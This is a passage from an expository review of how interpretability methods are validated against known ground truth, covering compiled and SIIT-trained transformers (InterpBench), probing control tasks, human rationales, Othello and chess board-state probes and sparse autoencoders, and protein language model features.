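A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a task. Dense labels can't be used to check whether a method has found the right circuit, because they describe only the inputs to a natural network. Synthetic activations can't be used either, because their true features are known but no network computes anything with them. Researchers have therefore trained artificial transformers to contain circuits they chose.

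### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it. Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention heads and MLPs.

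One of the programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", preceded by a marker for the start of the sequence, the compiled network works as follows:

1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because every block must have an attention layer and an MLP.
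2. The first MLP looks up each token and writes the values of `is_x` into the residual stream: 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. An attention head in the second block attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, and averages their `is_x` values. The results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.
4. The last MLP does nothing, and the network outputs these four fractions.

The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the tokens, their positions and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Every variable keeps its own dimensions from the first layer to the last, so a researcher can follow the whole computation by reading their values.

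Networks trained on data are much harder to interpret than compiled ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero and that no features are in superposition. A method could do well on such a network by exploiting these properties. Lindner and colleagues themselves describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement rather than a full validation.

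They also tried to make the networks more realistic by learning a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program above still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed version apparently stored the position as a single number, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

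### Training with swapped activations

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains a new network while controlling its mechanism. In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on one input, the base, but replace one component's activations with those it has on another input, the source. For example, if the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x c a", they can replace the output of the MLP that computes `is_x`. The compiled network then outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the correct answer for the source, because the attention head uses only `is_x`. IIT pairs this MLP with an MLP in the new network and trains the new network to produce the same output after the same swap.

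The flaw is that IIT never intervenes on components without a counterpart in the compiled network. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the intended circuit. Say that node A, the intended one, computes $3x + 2$, node B computes $x$, node C computes $-x$, and the output is their sum. With a base of $x = 1$ and a source of $x = 4$, the swaps have these results:

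| Node swapped | Network's output | Output if only A mattered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | 5 |

IIT checks only the first two rows, so this network passes even though B and C both affect the output. Other networks could pass while B and C perform part of the computation intended for A.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a third kind of check and called the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). Let $H$ be the compiled network, $N$ the network in training, $b$ the base, $s$ the source and $y_b$ the correct output for the base. The subscript $V \leftarrow s$ means that component $V$ has its activations from the source. The three losses are

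$$L_{IIT} = \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

$$L_{strict} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

$$L_{behaviour} = \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big)$$

Here $\Pi(V)$ is the part of $N$ paired with $V$, and $U$ is a component of $N$ with no counterpart in $H$. The first loss trains the circuit to respond to swaps as the program would. The strictness loss penalises any change in the output caused by swapping a component outside the circuit, so it would penalise nodes B and C. The behaviour loss is the ordinary training loss for the task.

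The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer. Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads are left over as components outside the circuit. The 16 main models were trained until validation accuracy reached 100% on both kinds of swap. In networks trained without the strictness loss for comparison, components outside the circuit often had large effects on the output.

The full InterpBench collection has 86 models. Gupta and colleagues made 85 of them from RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection, TracrBench. The last model performs indirect object identification (IOI), completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

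### Five methods on the main models

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods of finding circuits:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, intervening on one connection at a time and removing it if the output changes by less than a threshold.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many.
- Edgewise SP does the same for individual connections.
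- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, without intervening on each.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) makes these estimates more accurate by averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does for heatmaps.

Each method ranks the connections, and its score is the AUROC of that ranking against the planted circuit. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen task is higher than the other method's, so 0.5 means no difference. The last column comes from *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), which reran the methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench.

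| Method | p-value against ACDC (2024) | Effect size in favour of ACDC (2024) | Median AUROC (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | | | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 | 0.975 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.028 | 0.54 | 0.855 |
| SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 | 0.848 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 | 0.960 |

The clearest results in 2024 were that ACDC beat SP and that plain EAP did badly. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown either ACDC or SP to be better. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, although 16 tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good.

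For edgewise SP, the p-value of 0.028 suggests a real difference from ACDC, but the effect size of 0.54 suggests almost none. The p-values are consistent with a test that compares two methods task by task, whereas the effect size pools all the tasks. ACDC therefore probably beat edgewise SP fairly consistently but by small margins.

Two years later, plain EAP came close to the best methods and clearly beat both versions of SP. The two studies used at least partly different models, and their software and settings may also have differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. The ranking also depends on how the AUROC is calculated. In the table, Tan and colleagues used every possible cutoff for the methods that score each connection. When they compared circuits at only ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG rather than ACDC had the highest median.

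These AUROCs make the methods look more accurate than they are because true connections are rare. The median planted circuit contains only 5.7% of a model's connections. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to at most as many connections as the true circuit has, ACDC had a median precision of 0.71 and a median recall of 0.56, so it missed about 44% of the connections in a typical circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that missed connections made up 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's on 16 InterpBench models.

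### Fewer circuits than models

InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the 84 models they considered because these had the same circuits as eight others, and one more because it was defective. Many of the programs apply a function such as squaring or doubling to each number separately, which needs only one MLP. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that the 84 circuits average 1.94 components.

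This may affect the 2024 comparison too. In eight of the 16 main models, all the components in the circuit had the same measured effect, which suggests that each of these circuits contains only one component. If several tasks share a circuit, the results are not 16 independent pieces of evidence, and the p-values are too low.

Making more models is not simple either. Tan and colleagues used SIIT to train networks for 30 more programs. Twenty-one of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and another could not be checked because its program took too long to compile. Anyone who trains a network to contain a known circuit therefore has to test whether the training worked.

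### Whether the planted circuit is the true one

All of these scores depend on the network actually using the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested this by intervening on one component at a time. Interchange interventions on components outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs in any of the 16 models, and usually none, while interventions on most components inside the circuits changed every output. Mean ablation, which replaces a component's activations with their average over the dataset, separated the two groups about as clearly. This helps confirm the result because training had not used mean ablation.

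Zero ablation, which replaces a component's activations with zeros, sometimes changed the output even when the component was outside the circuit. In the model trained on the fraction program, zeroing one such component changed 43% of outputs. In the model for a related task about open and closed brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75%. In the other 14 models, the highest figure was 11%. The large effects were therefore concentrated in the two tasks whose outputs are continuous numbers, where Gupta and colleagues counted any difference of 0.05 or more as a change.

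One possible cause of this, which the strictness loss permits, is a node outside the circuit that supplies a constant, such as the 2 in the $3x + 2$ example. The node's activation would be the same for every input, so swapping it or replacing it with its average would change nothing, but setting it to zero would remove the 2. Whether such a node belongs to the circuit depends on the definition, because it contributes to the answer but carries no information about the input. Gupta and colleagues also note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable, because zero may be a value the component never normally takes.

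Stronger evidence comes from ablating all the components outside the circuit at once. If each component's output were constant, replacing the outputs with their averages would change nothing. But accuracy on the 14 classification tasks fell to between 63%, for a network that only has to copy its input, and 100%, with a median of about 90%. For the fraction program, none of the network's outputs were within 0.05 of the correct value, and 84% were within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

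Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual activations produced by changing many components together. They may be right, but the drop also means that components outside the circuit vary with the input in ways that jointly affect the output. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) suggests how this could happen. The original strictness loss swaps one component at a time, so two heads outside the circuit could learn to compensate for swaps in each other. The paper's remedy is to swap each component outside the circuit with a probability of 50%, so that training often changes several together. Gupta and colleagues used this version for the 69 models they added after the main evaluation. Repeating the joint ablation on those models would show whether the remedy worked.

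The known answer is also limited to whole components. SIIT specifies which attention head carries a variable but not how the head computes it, so Gupta and colleagues merged each head's internal connections before scoring. SIIT also doesn't specify the variable's format. Swapping activations tests whether a component carries the right information, and a network could pass whether it stored a position as one number or in several dimensions. The compressed sorting network shows that such differences occur. InterpBench is therefore better suited to testing methods that find components than methods that find directions within them.

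### Small gradients

The training may also have made the test unfair to methods that rely on gradients. Gupta and colleagues found that the trained models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued to 100% accuracy on both kinds of swap. Once a network's outputs are almost exactly right, a small change in an activation hardly affects the loss, so the gradient reveals little about which connections matter. ACDC avoids this problem because it changes the activations and measures the result.

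A language model trained on varied text is unlikely to be this close to perfect on its task, so the handicap may be specific to the benchmark. In that case, the poor results of SP and plain EAP in 2024 would not be a good reason to avoid them on natural models. But small gradients can't be the whole explanation, since EAP-IG also relies on gradients and did well on the same networks. Its integration path includes points where the output is still changing, which probably helps. EAP's much better results in 2026 also suggest that the details of the evaluation matter. Training some models for less time and comparing the rankings would test the explanation.

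### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the SIIT networks resemble ordinary ones. The first is the distribution of their weights. For the fraction program, they measured the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, between the weights of several networks and those of a network trained in the usual way. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the SIIT network. The low value shows little more than that the SIIT network's weights aren't mostly zero, because shuffling all of a trained network's weights would destroy what it had learned without changing their distribution.

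The second kind of evidence is more relevant to the benchmark's purpose. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, ablated everything it rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for SIIT networks correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks. ACDC also tended to find circuits more easily in Tracr networks than in SIIT networks. Networks trained with plain IIT were slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. They consider these differences too small to support a conclusion, but SIIT's strictness may make its networks somewhat less realistic.

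In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that intervening on a single component of the hand-found IOI circuit changed 2.8% of outputs on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. They take this as a reason not to use hand-found circuits as ground truth. It may equally mean that natural networks spread a task over many components that can substitute for one another. SIIT trains networks to have a sharp boundary between the circuit and everything else, so a method that works well on them may work less well on networks without one.

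There is better evidence that the planted programs are plausible. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with small, ordinarily trained transformers, rewrote them as RASP programs, and used interventions to find a small part that was sufficient for the task. They often recovered simple programs from networks that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training. These were also small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, so the result supports the realism of InterpBench's programs more than the realism of its scale.

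### More than one task per network

Each InterpBench model performs only one task. A language model, by contrast, contains many circuits, which probably share components, and an interpretability method has to separate the relevant circuit from the rest. A model with one task also has few features, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on the InterpBench models.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers in which several known circuits run through the same MLP. They hoped that single neurons would serve several unrelated tasks, as neurons in normally trained networks often do, but did not have time to check. The models therefore test interpretability methods on overlapping circuits, but may not test them on superposition.

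*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses SIIT to plant the same program in transformers with different numbers of layers and heads, which makes it possible to test whether a method recognises the same algorithm in different networks. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes an IOI model trained with SIIT to report precision and recall.

Khan and colleagues used the 84 program-based models to test explanations of what each component does. They gave language-model agents the correct circuit and asked them to run experiments on it, assign each component one of five roles and describe the task. The right answers came from the source program. The researchers left out IOI because an agent might remember the published explanation.

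The best agent assigned the correct role to 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Written descriptions of the components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The best agent at describing the overall task was right 83% of the time. An agent can evidently work out what a small network does without fully understanding how its parts do it, and scoring only the task description would not have revealed this.

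*Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model, layer by layer, to reproduce the internal representations of a compiled program. The result is a real language model with many other abilities, but the ground truth covers only the injected algorithm. If the model already had its own way of doing the task, the two mechanisms might operate side by side, and an interpretability method that correctly reported the original one would be marked wrong. The paper also mentions ALTA and PSL, two newer alternatives to RASP that could widen the choice of programs.

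## Dense labels in text, board games and proteins

A planted circuit gives researchers an exact answer, but only for a network they built or trained for the purpose. When the input is a sequence, they can often use an ordinary network and take the known answer from the data. Each step in the sequence has a label, just as each pixel does in a segmentation map. The labels might give the part of speech of each word, the contents of all 64 squares after each move of a game, or an annotation for each amino acid in a protein. Like pixel labels, these describe the input, and researchers have more reason in some cases than in others to expect the network to represent what the labels describe.

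### Parts of speech and random tags

In the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences, every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags and a place in a syntax tree. Probes can predict these labels very accurately from a language model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether this accuracy shows that the activations encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. If the activations identify the word, a large enough probe can learn any labelling.

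They measured this with control tasks. Each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always have tag 7 and "ran" tag 31. The tags follow no grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. For syntax, each word gets a random rule: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, the results in per cent were:

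| Labels | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Syntax links | bilinear (one weight matrix) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Syntax links | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising. On syntax, this probe learned the random links slightly better than the real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and barely reduced accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably help.

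Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there, and many words nearly always have the same tag.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. It prompted the language model instead of training a separate classifier, and still reached 74.48% on random tags. The objection seems right, because the random tags depend only on the word's identity, which the activations contain. Selectivity therefore compares how easily a probe can extract the real labels and the random tags, and doesn't separate what is in the activations from what isn't.

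*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) directly measures how easily labels can be extracted from activations. It estimates how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Labels that pair thousands of words with arbitrary tags take many bits to send. This score needs less tuning than selectivity, which depends heavily on the size of the probe.

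Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues present them as a standard baseline. It is hard, however, to choose random labels that allow the shortcut one is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with an AUROC that was higher on average by 0.28 for a LLaMA model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

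### Words that people mark as evidence

For attribution methods, the closest thing in text to an object mask is a human rationale, the words or sentences a person marks as justifying a label. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) brought together seven datasets with such rationales, including film reviews and claims to check against source texts. Annotators agreed fairly well about which words to mark, with F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.87 on the six datasets where the team measured agreement.

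Rationales are often less complete than pixel labels. An annotator who has found one clearly negative sentence in a review may not mark the next three, and a method that highlights those three will look wrong. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive rationales for some of the test sets.

They also measured faithfulness separately. If $m(x)$ is the model's probability for its predicted label and $r$ is the set of highlighted words, then

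$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.50 without the words "beautifully acted" and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.40, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05, so the words matter a great deal and are almost enough by themselves. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

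The next table compares ways of scoring words for the same classifier. Agreement is the AUPRC against human rationales, and removal is the average comprehensiveness after removing the top-scoring 1% to 50% of words. The task in MultiRC is reading comprehension, and the task in e-SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

| Word scores | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: removal | MultiRC: agreement | MultiRC: removal | e-SNLI: agreement | e-SNLI: removal |
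|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews and MultiRC, ranking the three methods by agreement with people gives the opposite order to ranking them by comprehensiveness. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. The two rankings match on e-SNLI, so plausible explanations can also be faithful, but agreement with people doesn't establish that they are.

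LIME leads on the removal test partly because it computes its scores by removing words and observing the output. Removing words also produces text unlike the model's training data, and deletion tests on images have the same problem.

Classifiers that select some words and then classify using only those provide evidence without deleting words from the input. DeYoung and colleagues treat these selections as faithful by construction. On e-SNLI, one such classifier learned from human rationales and another only from the labels. They classified almost equally well (0.917 and 0.903), but their selections matched the human ones with token F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.379. A benchmark based on agreement with human rationales would rate the second classifier's explanations far lower, although it too relied on exactly the words it selected.

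### The state of the board

Game records have much better labels, because a program can replay the moves and compute what is on every square at every step, with no need for an annotator. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C4", and learned to predict the next move.

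We can expect the network to represent the board because the legality of a move depends on which squares are occupied and by whom, and a disc may have changed colour many times since a player placed it. Memorising games would not be enough to predict legal moves this well. When Li and colleagues left every game with one of the four possible openings out of the training data, only 0.02% of the network's top predictions were illegal. Grammar also constrains the next word of an English sentence, but a language model need not use the Penn Treebank's 45 categories to predict it.

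Probes with a hidden layer read the squares with an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, but linear probes never got below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because of the choice of labels. Li and colleagues had labelled the squares "black", "white" or "empty". With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", defined from the side of the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The original labels were complete and correct, but they didn't match how the network represents the board. A researcher with only those labels and a linear probe would have concluded that the network barely tracks the board.

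### Editing the board inside the network

Both groups then tested whether the network uses what the probes read. Nanda and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Take a partial game and choose a disc to flip, say from "yours" to "mine".
2. Add the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the network's activations in each layer.
3. Work out from the rules which moves would be legal on the altered board.
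4. Compare these with the network's top predictions and count the moves it wrongly includes or leaves out.

The average was 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with unedited activations. Li and colleagues had reached 0.12 with a more complicated edit. They also tried boards that no legal game could produce, for which the network can't have memorised the right moves, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

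Here, changing the variable changes the output as the rules predict, which is evidence that the network uses the variable. A control task cannot show this, because even a selective probe might be reading a by-product that the rest of the network does not use. The rules also specify exactly what the new output should be, which is rare in interpretability.

A list of labels that is correct and causally relevant may still miss structure. A full set of linear probes has 192 directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced them with one vector per square, one per state and a rule for combining the two. This probe had 57.5% as many parameters, was 99% accurate and supported edits with almost no errors. Lee and colleagues could also recover the separately trained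 linear probes from it, so the 192 directions are apparently projections of a more compact scheme that square-by-square labels don't capture.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used these known variables to test SAEs. They trained over 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and over 500 on a similar network trained on 16 million human chess games. The labels are yes-or-no properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". There are 768 for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

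Coverage finds the best single latent for each property $g$ in the set $G$ and averages the F1 scores:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is "on" when the activation of latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. Board reconstruction can use several latents to predict each property. It first uses 1,000 games to find, for each property, every latent for which the property is present at least 95% of the time the latent is active. On another 1,000 games, it predicts the property whenever any of these latents is active, and computes the F1 score for each board.

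For example, suppose one latent is active only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and another only when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled. If each finds a different 40% of the knights and makes no mistakes, each has an F1 of 0.57, and so does coverage. Together they find 80%, for an F1 of 0.89. The best scores were:

| Score | Linear probe | SAE, trained network | SAE, network with random weights |
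|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Together, the latents encode most of the board state, but a single latent seldom represents a single square. An appendix table lists lower chess scores for the best SAE, 0.41 and 0.67, so the gap between SAEs and probes may be larger than it appears here.

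*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that low SAE coverage means little until one has checked that the model represents the property. The probes show that the model does represent piece positions, so the SAEs must be missing something. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others, the best SAE latent scored 0.38, but the probe scored only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks clearly.

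High scores can also mislead. The property "the player still has a queen" had a coverage of 0.96 on the trained network and 0.93 on the random one, presumably because queens tend to be captured as the game goes on and a latent can track the move number. "The player is in check" scored a perfect 1.00, but chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, so a latent could get this score just by detecting the symbol. For a similar reason, Karvonen and colleagues did not count pieces still on their starting squares. Counting them would have raised the reconstruction score of a first-layer SAE from 0.01 to 0.52, even though probes find little information about the board in that layer.

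SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher on matching the board than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good by the older measures of sparsity and how well the network worked with reconstructed activations. The scores have been less useful for choosing between SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference between Matryoshka and four other designs when few latents were active.

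In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used Othello-GPT to test for rules instead of board positions. They detected illegal moves without labels by measuring how far the activations move from one step to the next. The AUROC was about 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of a Gated SAE, the best of eight designs.

### How much of the board the task requires

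The argument from the rules has limits, because simpler heuristics may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes has the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Edits to the network's internal representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and the heuristics.

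*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small datasets that assigned arbitrary outputs to boards. A model that organises its knowledge by board should then give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position, and different answers for different positions. Instead, the models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next.

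This is compatible with the successful edits, because the researchers chose edits that change the set of legal moves. Those edits show that the network uses the squares that matter for the next move, but they don't test squares that have no effect on that move.

Another possibility is that the network tracks some squares because they help it predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a model "myopically", so that its computation at each step served only the next prediction. This model represented the board much less than one trained normally. But it also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so the comparison is only suggestive.

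### Amino acids

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden positions in them. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database, records which positions bind a metal, form a chemical bond or belong to a known structural unit called a domain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each layer of a small protein model, ESM-2, and matched the latents to 433 Swiss-Prot concepts.

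Simon and Zou first had to change how the F1 score counts recall. One latent was active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. They therefore counted a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere inside it, which raised the recall to 1. The change is sensible, but a match now means that the latent marks something characteristic of the domain, not necessarily that it represents the whole domain.

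In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. Simon and Zou consider this strong evidence of superposition. However, there were 32 times as many latents as neurons, so the difference in proportions is much smaller, about 25% of latents compared with 14% of neurons. The number of different concepts matched, 143 by latents and 15 by neurons, is better evidence, though a larger dictionary has an advantage there too.

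The best control was to train new SAEs on ESM-2 after shuffling its weights. None of these SAEs' latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched a type of amino acid. As with chess notation, even when a network has learned nothing, an SAE trained on it can recover what is explicit in the input.

*RumiFold* (2026) repeated the exercise on a language model trained to predict how proteins fold, using 562 concepts for single positions and 8,714 for whole proteins. It labelled 13.7% of the latents, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled latents detect a protein family and are active at a few positions in each member. Only about one in a hundred is specific to a kind of position, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96).

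### Errors or discoveries

Over 80% of the latents in *InterPLM* match no label. Some missing labels are expected, as in Broden, but protein data has larger gaps because each label may need laboratory work. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one specialised database contained only about 350 short functional patterns by 2025.

The easier case is a latent that matches a concept well but is also active where the label is absent. For example, one latent marks a single position in a pattern called the Nudix box. Simon and Zou found that it was strongly active on one protein that lacked the Swiss-Prot label. The surrounding sequence resembled the labelled examples, and InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif for that protein. The apparent false positive was therefore probably a missing label in Swiss-Prot, although the InterPro entry shows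 only that the motif is somewhere in the protein. Another latent suggests binding sites in certain bacterial enzymes, but no database could confirm the prediction, and Simon and Zou say that it needs further validation.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how many false positives are discoveries. A fairer estimate would come from matching latents against an old release of Swiss-Prot, then counting how many of the false positives were labelled in later releases.

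Latents without any matching concept are harder to judge. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a latent from examples of proteins that activate it, then predict from the description how strongly other proteins would activate it. Across 1,200 latents, the median correlation with the true values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on whether the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The test is useful but lenient, because the model predicts only the highest activation in each protein. A description that names the right protein family may therefore be enough, even if it is wrong about the position.

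Later work has taken automatic description further. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary in which GPT-5 agents had described all 16,384 latents. A language model can write a plausible description of almost any list of proteins, so a latent with a description may still have no biological meaning. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) takes the safer approach of adding labels for the local shape of the chain around each amino acid.

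Interventions can show that a latent affects the output. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine. When Simon and Zou strengthened latents for this repeating pattern at one glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. This is good evidence that the repeat latents encode the pattern, but Simon and Zou chose this example because its result is easy to check. Nobody has a rule for what the rest of a protein should look like after a binding-site latent is edited.

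### Comparing the labels

| Labels | Complete? | Does the task require the variable? | Can researchers intervene and check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech and syntax | Yes, within one scheme of grammar | Grammar helps, but not necessarily in these categories | They can edit activations, but rarely know the one correct new output |
| Human rationales | Often not, unless annotators marked all the evidence | No, a classifier may rely on other words | They can remove words, but the remaining text is unnatural |
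| Board games | Yes for squares, no for strategy | Yes, for squares that affect the next move | Yes, the rules give the exact answer |
| Proteins | No, many sites have no label | Probably for some patterns that help to fill in hidden positions | Only for simple patterns so far |

Incomplete labels make good latents look wrong, so they mostly affect how to interpret false positives. If the task doesn't require a variable, a method that fails to find it may be right. Without an intervention, a method that does find it may have found something the network never uses. Part-of-speech labels are complete, but the task doesn't require them and there is no intervention to test whether the network uses them, so researchers argued for years about what nearly perfect probe accuracy meant.

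## Whether validation carries over to language models

Tests on labelled photographs, compiled programs and board games help researchers who study large language models only if something carries over. Three things might:

- The ranking of methods might hold, so that a method that beats another on a planted circuit also beats it on a language model.
- Failures might hold, so that a method that fails an easy test also fails on a language model, even if passing the easy test promises nothing.
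- The reliability of a score might hold, so that a score that follows the truth where researchers know it also follows the truth where they don't.

### How text differs from labelled photographs

Text has no equivalent of the outline that separates a lamp from the wall behind it in a photograph. The word "Paris" implies a country, a continent and a language, and a language model may store all three in its activations at that word. Labelling every word, as the Penn Treebank does, doesn't separate them. Some properties, such as sarcasm, don't belong to any particular word.

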